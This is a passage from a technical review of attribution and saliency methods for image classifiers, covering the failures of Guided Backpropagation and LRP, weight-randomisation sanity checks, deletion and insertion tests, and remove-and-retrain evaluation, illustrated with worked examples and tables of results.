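Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved that Guided Backpropagation approximately reproduces the input picture in a network with random weights, one convolutional layer and enough filters. A filter is the set of weights that a convolutional unit applies to a small patch of the picture.

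Suppose a patch of two pixels has the values (1, 0) and four filters respond to it: (0.6, 0.8), (0.6, −0.8), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). The next layer computes the logit as a weighted sum of the four responses, so the gradient for the patch is the same weighted sum of the filters. Guided Backpropagation leaves out the filters with negative weights.

| Method | Weights +1, −1, −1, +1 | Weights −1, +1, +1, −1 |
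|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0, 0.4) | (0, −0.4) |
| Guided Backpropagation | (1.4, 0.2) | (1.4, −0.2) |

Reversing all the weights turns evidence for the class into evidence against it, and the gradient changes sign. Guided Backpropagation's result hardly changes and closely resembles the patch (1, 0) in both cases. A filter is active only if it points roughly in the same direction as the patch, so adding up active filters with positive weights gives something like the patch, whichever filters they are. When the weights have both signs, the filters' common direction tends to cancel.

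The reconstruction works well in convolutional networks because their filters are small. Nie and colleagues calculate that about a thousand filters are enough for a good approximation when each covers 3 by 3 pixels in three colours. In a fully connected network, each hidden unit takes the whole picture as input. For a picture of only 64 by 64 pixels, even 70,000 of these units gave a worse reconstruction than 64 convolutional filters.

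With a trained network, Guided Backpropagation reconstructs only part of the picture. The network's early filters respond to edges, so patches without edges disappear from the map, and later convolutional layers remove more of the background. This makes the map look as if it picks out the important object. But when Nie and colleagues kept the trained convolutional layers of VGG-16, another photo classifier, and randomised the layers after them, the map remained almost the same. They also altered a photo of a panda slightly so that the network classified it as a busby, a kind of fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, while the Guided Backpropagation map still showed the panda.

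### How later layers lose their influence

Some forms of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) fail in a different way. Sixt and colleagues tested a range of methods that modify the backward pass and found that all except DeepLIFT ignored the later layers. With LRP's α = 1, β = 0 rule, for example, the maps explaining "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" for one photo of both animals were practically identical. LRP's basic rule did not ignore the later layers, but they counted it as a gradient method because it equals gradient times input in ordinary ReLU networks.

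That rule passes down only positive shares of relevance. Suppose each layer has two units. Unit 1 passes 70% of its relevance to unit 1 in the layer below and 30% to unit 2, while unit 2 passes 40% to unit 1 and 60% to unit 2. The explanation for "cat" starts with all the relevance on unit 1, and the explanation for "dog" starts with all of it on unit 2.

| Layers passed | Relevance for "cat" | Relevance for "dog" |
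|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.40, 0.60) |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) |
| 5 | (0.572, 0.428) | (0.570, 0.430) |

After five layers, the two explanations are almost the same, because each layer mixes the relevance again and there are no negative shares to separate them. The backward pass is a product of matrices without negative entries. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, such a product approaches a matrix of rank 1 as the number of matrices grows. A rank-1 matrix turns every starting vector into a multiple of one fixed vector. They picture the possible results as a cone that narrows with every layer toward a single direction.

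Once this has happened, the last layer can only change the brightness of the map or flip all its signs at once, so the sign of a single pixel carries no information about that pixel. The researchers saw such flips when they randomised the last layer, and counted an inverted map as unchanged. The last layer's limited effect also explains why, in the ocean benchmark, the same rule gave every cell the sign of the prediction.

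To measure the effect, they started the backward pass from pairs of random relevance vectors and computed the cosine similarity of the results, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction. The similarity reached at least 0.99 for nearly all the modified methods.

Negative shares can keep explanations apart. If each unit passed 200% of its relevance to the same unit in the layer below and −100% to the other, the explanations for "cat" and "dog" would become (5, −4) and (−4, 5) after two layers. But LRP with α = 2 and β = 1 also uses negative shares, and its explanations still converged.

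The version of DeepLIFT that Sixt and colleagues analysed separates positive and negative contributions but lets each affect the other through negative weights. When they removed this interaction, DeepLIFT converged too, as their theory predicts. They didn't test DeepSHAP, but its usual Rescale rule passes signals through both positive and negative weights, so the convergence argument is no reason to expect it to fail.

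The composite LRP rule from the circles-and-squares test is a partial exception, because only its convolutional layers use a converging rule. Randomising the weights of VGG-16 changed its maps, but mainly by making whole regions stronger or weaker. The upper layers couldn't change which details stood out within a region. On ResNet-50, which has hardly any fully connected layers, the composite rule didn't solve the problem.

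### Discarding negative values before adding

Grad-CAM passes the tests even though its heatmaps contain no negative values. *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh and Navab, 2020) changed the step that discards negative values and showed that passing depends on when a method does this.

Suppose a photo shows a cat on the left and a dog on the right. One feature map responds to the cat's ears and another to the dog's muzzle. For the cat logit, the ears contribute +2 on the left and the muzzle −2 on the right. For the dog logit, the signs are reversed. Grad-CAM adds the contributions at each position and then sets negative sums to zero, so it highlights the left for "cat" and the right for "dog". If it took absolute values before adding, it would highlight both animals for both classes.

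Khakzar and colleagues built this version of Grad-CAM and also compared three methods that pass on only positive signals with counterparts that pass on both positive and negative ones. RectGrad, one of the positive-only methods, resembles Guided Backpropagation but keeps only the strongest positive contributions. For each photo, the researchers made one map for VGG-16's most likely class and one for its least likely class, then computed the correlation between the two maps' HOG descriptions.

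| Method | Positive values only | Both signs |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, last convolutional layer | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Guided Backpropagation, compared with the gradient | 0.99 | 0.44 |
| RectGrad | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| LRP, α = 1 and β = 0, compared with the basic rule | 0.99 | 0.59 |

A correlation of 0.99 means the map for the class the network scores lowest is nearly the same as the map for the class it predicts. Similarly, in the weight test, randomizing the weights hardly changed the maps from the positive-only methods but did change those from their counterparts.

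This is good evidence about the cause, because each comparison changes only one step of the method. It doesn't show that keeping both signs is enough. Khakzar and colleagues observed that the plain gradient, which keeps both signs, also looked much the same for different classes on many pictures.

### Is there a single cause?

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, argue that Guided Backpropagation, RectGrad and positive-only LRP all fail for the same reason. Each method filters out negative terms, so what remains resembles the activations of the layer below. Repeating this layer by layer eventually produces a map that resembles the input. This happens even with random weights, so randomising the weights changes the map little.

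Unlike Nie and colleagues' theory, this theory predicts that the maps will resemble the input whenever random weight vectors point equally often in every direction, even if they don't follow a normal distribution. Zheng and colleagues tried weights drawn from a ring, which meet this condition without being normally distributed, and the maps resembled the input about as closely as with normally distributed weights. The resemblance was significantly weaker with weights drawn uniformly from a square, which favour some directions.

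They also dispute the convergence argument. They reason that if later layers had no influence, changing them would leave the map unchanged. But when they deleted most of the weights in the upper layers instead of randomising them, much of the map's content disappeared. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the convergence theorem excludes matrices with empty columns or with columns that don't overlap, and deleting nearly all the weights is likely to produce such matrices. Both explanations may be right for the cases they cover.

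They argue that the maps these methods produce show which input information the network used, and that negative scores represent the same kind of information as positive ones. If so, a negative score from one of these methods isn't evidence against the class.

### When the task decides the result

A map can also be the same for a trained network and a random one because the correct map is the same for both. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is the only object in its image. A trained network uses the digit, and a random network may respond to it too, so a good method could highlight the digit for both. Many photographs have a similar problem because they show one object in the middle.

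They therefore designed tasks in which the trained network has to ignore something conspicuous. In one, each image combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon. The label always came from the group of classes that included espresso, so the network had to ignore the baboon. The trained network labeled about 77% of the test pairs correctly. Both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for this network, but both photographs for a random one. In another task, the picture contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or circle, and the maps changed depending on whether the network had learned to name the digit or the shape.

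Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the original test, passed this one. The result is compatible with Nie and colleagues' theory. Yona and Greenfeld compared a trained network with a completely random one, so the convolutional layers differed as well. If training teaches those layers to filter out baboons, a partial reconstruction of the picture will leave the baboon out. The experiment doesn't show that Guided Backpropagation can distinguish between two classes in the same network, which is where it fails most clearly.

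Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones. An experiment in *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021) also suggests this. On a small network trained on synthetic pictures, every method compared passed the test when all the weights were randomised.

### Noise scores well, and random layers keep some structure

Binder and colleagues object to using the weight test to rank methods. They noticed that Guided Backpropagation and several forms of LRP did worse than the gradient on this test, but clearly better on a test that covers parts of the picture and measures the effect on the output. They give two reasons to doubt the weight test's ranking.

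One is that noise looks like sensitivity. SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the scores in a patch of each map, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. If both variances are 0.04 and C is 0.001, two identical patches give 1, while two unrelated patches of pure noise give 0.012. The test treats low similarity as good, so a method that returned random numbers would do extremely well. Gradients of ReLU networks resemble noise to some extent, which helps the plain gradient pass.

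The other concerns the order of randomisation. When researchers start at the output, the lower layers keep their trained weights for most of the test. If those layers don't respond to a pixel, no later layer can, so a correct map should give that pixel a score near zero both before and after the later layers are randomised. Some of the similarity that the test counts against a method is therefore correct. Binder and colleagues randomised the layers of VGG-16 above layer 12 and found that LRP still gave low scores to a lake, some grass and areas of skin, and still highlighted the outline of a fish.

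Skip connections add to the problem. In networks such as ResNet-34, they carry a block's input past its layers and add it to the layers' output. Suppose a unit receives 5 through the skip connection and 1 from the layers, for a total of 6. If randomising the layers changes their contribution to −0.5, the unit still has 4.5. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of ResNet-34, the logits of the 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the originals. A faithful map should not change much when the network has changed so little.

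These objections are strong against rankings but weaker against the finding that a method gives the same map for a cat and a dog. Trained lower layers can explain why two maps share a background of low scores, but not why they agree almost perfectly when the network's reasons for the two classes must differ somewhere. Zheng and colleagues mention later revisions that change how the maps are processed, choose other tasks or average over samples to reduce the effect of noise. Averaging addresses the first of Binder and colleagues' two concerns, but not the second as long as the lower layers stay trained.

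### A reversed map would pass too

Researchers still use the weight test, and sometimes conclude too much from it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomises an image classifier block by block and finds low similarity between the maps. It takes this as a sign that the model uses the highlighted regions.

Low similarity between the maps from a trained network and a random one doesn't show that a method gives its scores the right sign. Suppose a method works perfectly, and someone multiplies all its scores by −1. This reverses the order of the pixels in both maps, so the rank correlation between them doesn't change. The reversed method therefore passes the test whenever the original does, even though every nonzero score has the wrong sign.

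The rank correlation also stays the same if someone swaps the left and right halves of every map, because the same pairs of scores enter the calculation, only at different positions. A method that always highlights the wrong half of the picture therefore gets the same result as one that highlights the correct half.

If a method's scores change when the network's weights are randomised, the scores depend on the weights, unless noise accounts for the change. This test cannot detect reversed signs, because that requires knowing the right ones. AttributionLab used a colour-counting network for which the right signs were known, and found that DeepSHAP got some of them wrong.

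## Can removing inputs show which method is right?

A removal test removes the highest-scoring features and records the network's output, which should drop if the scores are right. A map with every sign reversed should fail this test, even though it passes the weight-randomisation test. Researchers use removal tests widely because they need no ground truth and work on any trained network.

### Deletion, insertion and Sensitivity-n

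Suppose a network's logit is 3a + 2b + 0c − 4d, and all four features are 1 in the input and 0 at the baseline. The logit is then 1, and the correct attribution map is (3, 2, 0, −4). A second map, (3, 2, 0, 4), gives d the wrong sign.

The deletion test replaces features with their baseline values one by one, most relevant first, and averages the outputs along the way, so a low average is good. Gevaert and colleagues also describe removing the least relevant features first, in which case the output should stay high for as long as possible. The insertion test starts from a blank input and puts the most relevant features back first, so the output should rise quickly.

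| Test | Outputs with the correct map | Outputs with the wrong sign for d | Good result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, most relevant first | −2, −4, −4, 0 (average −2.5) | 5, 2, 0, 0 (average 1.75) | Low |
| Deletion, least relevant first | 5, 5, 3, 0 (average 3.25) | 1, −1, −4, 0 (average −1) | High |
| Insertion, most relevant first | 3, 5, 5, 1 (average 3.5) | −4, −1, 1, 1 (average −0.75) | High |

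Inserting the most relevant features first produces the same partly masked inputs as deleting the least relevant first, but in reverse order. The two tests differ only if they stop early. Gevaert and colleagues remove at most 15% of the pixels, because an image looks less like a real one as more pixels are removed.

The Sensitivity-n test measures how closely a method satisfies the Sensitivity-n property introduced earlier. It removes many random sets of n features and calculates the correlation between each set's total score and the resulting drop in output. Across the six pairs of features in the example, the correlation is 1 for the correct map and −0.33 for the map with one wrong sign.

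All these tests can therefore detect a wrong sign, but only if they use signed scores. If researchers rank features by absolute value, both maps give the order d, a, b, c, and the tests cannot distinguish them.

Even with signed scores, none of the tests checks whether zero is in the right place. Adding 5 to every correct score gives (8, 7, 5, 1), which makes d look like evidence for the class. The order stays the same, so the deletion and insertion curves do too. The total for each pair rises by 10, so the correlation stays at 1. A good result shows that a method ranks helpful features above harmful ones, but not that it gives them the right signs.

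### Inputs the network has never seen

Removing pixels leaves holes unlike anything in the network's training data. If the output falls, the cause may be either the missing information or the holes themselves.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on such pictures reached 63.53%, so the remaining pixels still contained most of the information needed, and most of the first network's drop in accuracy came from its unfamiliarity with the altered pictures.

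AttributionLab offers a way to measure whether this spoils the tests, because its hand-set network can respond erratically to unfamiliar colours. Zhang and colleagues ranked eight methods with each removal test, replacing pixels with black, and compared the rankings with the one based on ground truth. They reported much better agreement for a variant without the erratic response. However, the rankings that they print give different correlations from the ones they report:

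| Rank correlation with the truth | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported, with the effect | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Reported, without the effect | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Recalculated from the printed rankings, with | −0.36 | −0.19 | 0.02 |
| Recalculated from the printed rankings, without | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.43 |

Both versions point in the same direction, but neither comparison isolates the effect. For the first network, the true ranking uses only the pixels of the winning colour. For the second, it uses all coloured pixels and ignores signs. The deletion test ranks the eight methods in the same order on both networks, so its apparent improvement comes entirely from the change in the ranking it is compared with. The second network also may not actually lack the erratic channels. And with only eight methods, a rank correlation needs to exceed about 0.74 to be statistically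 significant. The experiment makes the worry plausible but doesn't give a reliable estimate of the size of the effect.

On the white-pixel network, where black really is the background, the tests agreed almost perfectly with the ground truth (0.94 to 1.00). This was nearly inevitable, because Zhang and colleagues had adapted the tests to count the steps that changed the remainder. That amounts to counting the white pixels removed, and the white pixels are the ground truth.

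Sensitivity-n also gave DeepSHAP a negative correlation on the colour-counting network, which Zhang and colleagues link to DeepSHAP's wrong signs. DeepSHAP's unsuitable baseline can't easily explain this result, because the test replaced removed pixels with black, the same colour as the baseline. But according to the appendix, Zhang and colleagues correlated the removed pixels' scores with the probability that remained, not with the drop in probability. If so, even correct scores would have a negative correlation.

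### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They compute an attribution map for every training and test picture, replace the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour, and train a new network from scratch on the altered pictures. Because the new network was trained on pictures with replaced pixels, any loss of accuracy should reflect missing information. Lower accuracy therefore indicates a better map.

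They did this for 18 variants of attribution methods on three photo collections, removing between 10% and 90% of the pixels and training five networks each time. The gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than choosing pixels at random. SmoothGrad did worse than the single gradient maps it averages. Only VarGrad and the version of SmoothGrad that squares the gradients clearly beat random choice.

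Later studies found similar patterns on CIFAR-10. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), accuracy did not drop for DeepSHAP, Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation until 70% of the pixels had been removed. Grad-CAM and extremal perturbation did much better.

Gevaert and colleagues left ROAR out of their benchmark because they think it tests the data rather than the model. A retrained network can use information that the original network ignored. It may also learn from the shape of the removed area, for example by recognizing a bird from its outline.

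A demonstration by Hooker and colleagues supports the first point. They generated data with 16 features, only four of which contained information about the label, and ranked the 12 uninformative features as most important. Removing those 12 quickly ruined a linear model's accuracy when they didn't retrain it, but when they did, accuracy held until they began removing the informative features. They conclude that only the test with retraining reveals the bad ranking.

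But all 16 features also shared a source of noise. The 12 uninformative ones were therefore suppressor variables, which the best linear model uses to subtract the noise from the other four. Removing them without retraining harmed the original model, which correctly showed that it relied on them. ROAR was also correct that the 12 features aren't needed to make predictions from this data. The four informative features contain the noise in different proportions, so the retrained model can combine them to cancel it.

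Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, use a related measure, DiffROAR, that doesn't need a comparison with random pixels. They train one network on only the pixels with the largest gradients and another on only those with the smallest, then subtract the second network's accuracy from the first's. Gradients from ordinarily trained networks often scored badly, while those from networks trained to resist adversarial changes scored reasonably well. DiffROAR ranks gradients by size, so it doesn't test whether their signs are right.

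### Blurring a map improves its score

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that ROAR gives better scores to smooth maps. They blurred attribution maps without using the network or the picture, so the blurring could not add information about the network. It still improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. A filter that spreads each local maximum over its neighbours improved it in 74. The results were similar for ROAD, a variant of ROAR that removes pixels differently.

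The reason is probably that neighbouring pixels resemble each other. A network can fill in single missing pixels from their surroundings, but not a large hole. On a collection of bird photographs, a network retrained with a random 50% of the pixels removed had 71% accuracy, compared with 28% when the removed pixels formed one random rectangle of the same area.

This gives Grad-CAM an advantage over methods that score single pixels. Consistent with this, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* reports that its own method did slightly worse than Grad-CAM on ROAR until the researchers smoothed its maps.

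### How negative scores leak the class

Cai and colleagues offer another explanation for the poor results, which they call the Sign issue. ROAR removes the highest-scoring pixels first. When it has removed 90%, the pixels that remain have the lowest scores and include the most strongly negative ones. Strongly negative pixels are often evidence for another class, so a new network can learn from them.

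The removal can even make such evidence more useful. Suppose there are 100 pictures of a 7 and 100 of a 1, and an upright stroke appears in 40 of the sevens and 80 of the ones. In the original data, a picture with the stroke is twice as likely to be a 1 as a 7. The stroke has a high positive score in the ones, so ROAR deletes it there, but it has a negative score in the sevens and stays. Afterwards, the stroke appears only in 40 sevens, so the new network can identify those sevens with certainty, even though the attribution scores were correct.

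Cai and colleagues prove a general version for features that two or more classes share. The proof assumes that ROAR deletes the feature wherever it is positive and nowhere else. Real maps are less tidy, but negative scores on the pictured object are common. Some come from weak positive contributors, which raise the class's own logit but raise competing classes' logits more.

This could explain why VarGrad and squared SmoothGrad did well in the original study. They produce no negative scores, so ROAR removes all the pixels they mark as relevant. Cai and colleagues point out that Hooker's group was comparing signed maps with unsigned ones.

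### Keeping the top features

One fix is to remove pixels in order of absolute score, so that strongly negative pixels go too. Cai and colleagues prefer a second fix, which keeps the highest-scoring pixels, removes the rest and retrains. High accuracy after retraining then indicates a good method. Hooker and colleagues had tried this order and judged it poor at telling methods apart. Cai and colleagues attribute that conclusion to the mixture of signed and unsigned maps.

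The table shows the accuracy of new networks trained on only 10% of the pixels, in per cent. STL10 is another collection of photographs.

| Dataset | Pixels left | Random | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Lowest scores (ROAR) | 78.6 | 88.9 | 89.3 | 97.0 |
| Handwritten digits | Highest scores | 78.6 | 94.4 | 97.3 | 99.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Lowest scores (ROAR) | 63.3 | 74.1 | 84.2 | 79.5 |
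| CIFAR-10 | Highest scores | 63.3 | 72.6 | 83.5 | 83.9 |
| STL10 | Lowest scores (ROAR) | 60.2 | 62.2 | 65.9 | 60.7 |
| STL10 | Highest scores | 60.2 | 60.4 | 62.7 | 72.0 |

Lower is better in the ROAR rows, and every method there does worse than random. Integrated Gradients comes first in every other row, although its lead on CIFAR-10 is within the margin of error.

The digit results are weaker evidence about the method than they seem. Integrated Gradients gives the black background a score of zero, so its highest and lowest scores both lie on the digit. The highest-scoring tenth of the pixels and the lowest-scoring tenth therefore both give the new network a good part of the digit, while a random tenth is mostly background.

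Full retraining is slow and produces a different network from the one the maps explain. Cai and colleagues therefore also fine-tune the original network on a sample of the altered pictures. The fastest version adjusts only the last layer, using 10% of the training pictures, and is about 100 times faster than full retraining. It leaves the earlier layers unchanged, so the test stays closer to the original network.

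They used this version on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 and with SwinT, a transformer from the same family as Swin-B. For each method, they measured accuracy after keeping the pixels with the highest signed scores, and again after removing the pixels with the highest absolute scores. The table gives the gap between the two accuracies in percentage points, averaged over removing 0 to 90% of the pixels. A good method has a large gap.

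| Method | ResNet-50 | SwinT |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2.84 | −5.02 |
| SmoothGrad | 9.58 | 14.43 |
| Gradient times input | 13.04 | 2.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | 21.50 | 3.31 |
| Expected Gradients | 20.73 | 15.59 |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | 30.07 | 30.05 |

Smoothed Integrated Gradients adds noise to the points along the path from baseline to input.

The plain gradient did find pixels that mattered on ResNet-50. Removing the half with the largest absolute gradients left accuracy at 27.7%, compared with 38.1% for random removal. But keeping the half with the highest signed gradients gave only 32.4%, worse than random. One likely reason is that the test measures how much each pixel contributes to the output, while the gradient measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in that pixel.

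Even when pixels are removed by absolute score, the methods don't always beat random removal. On CIFAR-10, none of the three did when 90% of the pixels were removed and only the last layer was adjusted.

### Why did Integrated Gradients fail on SwinT?

On SwinT, Integrated Gradients maps were hardly better than random ones. Keeping the top half of the pixels left accuracy at 52.0%, compared with 45.4% for a random half. Removing the half with the strongest scores left it at 48.0%, so those pixels mattered slightly less than random ones.

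Cai and colleagues suggest two causes. The output may stay flat along most of the path from baseline to input, so that most sampled gradients come from the flat part. Integrated Gradients would then behave much like gradient times input, and the two methods do have similar results on SwinT. If the software took too few steps to sample the part where the output changes, a completeness check would reveal it, but the paper doesn't report one.

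The other suggestion is that effects cancel along the straight path. Their example is (x₁ − x₂)² at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0). The two inputs are equal all along the path, so the gradient is zero and both features score 0 even though each matters. Cai and colleagues argue that adding noise to the path reveals such interactions, which would explain why the smoothed version succeeds.

Their example doesn't support that argument. The noise pushes the gradient up as often as down, so the average is still zero. The exact Shapley values are also zero, as are the attributions from any method that satisfies completeness and symmetry, because the output doesn't change and the two features are interchangeable. Noise can help with other functions, as when it moved SmoothGrad across the switch in the workshop example, but nobody has shown that this happened in SwinT. Expected Gradients, which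 uses many baselines, also did much better than Integrated Gradients there, so the choice of a single baseline may be part of the problem.

### Is a test that fits the theory independent evidence?

Before running their experiments, Cai and colleagues expected Integrated Gradients to beat SmoothGrad and SmoothGrad to beat the plain gradient, based on the theory behind each method. ROAR gave a different order and the keep tests gave the expected one, which they treat as evidence against ROAR and for the keep tests. They then cite the results as confirming that Integrated Gradients is superior.

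The last step is circular. If researchers choose a test because it ranks Integrated Gradients first, that ranking is not new evidence for the method. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) drew the opposite conclusion from the same kind of ROAR result. Integrated Gradients did badly even though it satisfies axioms such as completeness, and the paper took this as a reason to test methods instead of trusting their axioms.

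The keep tests also favour Integrated Gradients because they replace removed pixels with the same baseline that the method uses. This is reasonable for measuring what the pixels contributed relative to that baseline, but it puts methods without a baseline at a disadvantage.

Parts of the work don't depend on the methods ranking in the expected order. The argument about the 7 and the 1 holds whichever method ranks first. The failure on SwinT is also informative, because it shows that the test can produce results that contradict its designers' theory.

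Keeping the top pixels doesn't remove the leak, because the choice of pixels still depends on the class the original network predicted. Suppose a useless method kept the left half of every picture the network classifies as a cat and the right half of every picture it classifies as a dog. A new network could learn to infer the class from which half is missing. Such a leak makes a method look worse than it is in ROAR, but better than it is in a keep test.

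Cai and colleagues ran their tests only on trained networks. A network with known ground truth would provide a more independent check. The fastest keep test changes only the last layer, so researchers could run it on a hand-set network like the colour counter and see whether it ranks the methods correctly.

Their published numbers do allow one check of the signs. Reversing every sign in a map turns its highest-scoring pixels into its lowest-scoring ones, so the ROAR rows in the table of 10% results also show how each method would do in the keep test with its signs reversed. On the digits, Integrated Gradients would get 97.0% with reversed signs, more than the plain gradient gets with its signs unchanged. On CIFAR-10, reversed SmoothGrad would get 84.2%, about the same as the best method. STL10 is the only dataset where reversing the signs would remove Integrated Gradients' whole advantage,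 lowering its result from 72.0% to 60.7%, about the level of random pixels.
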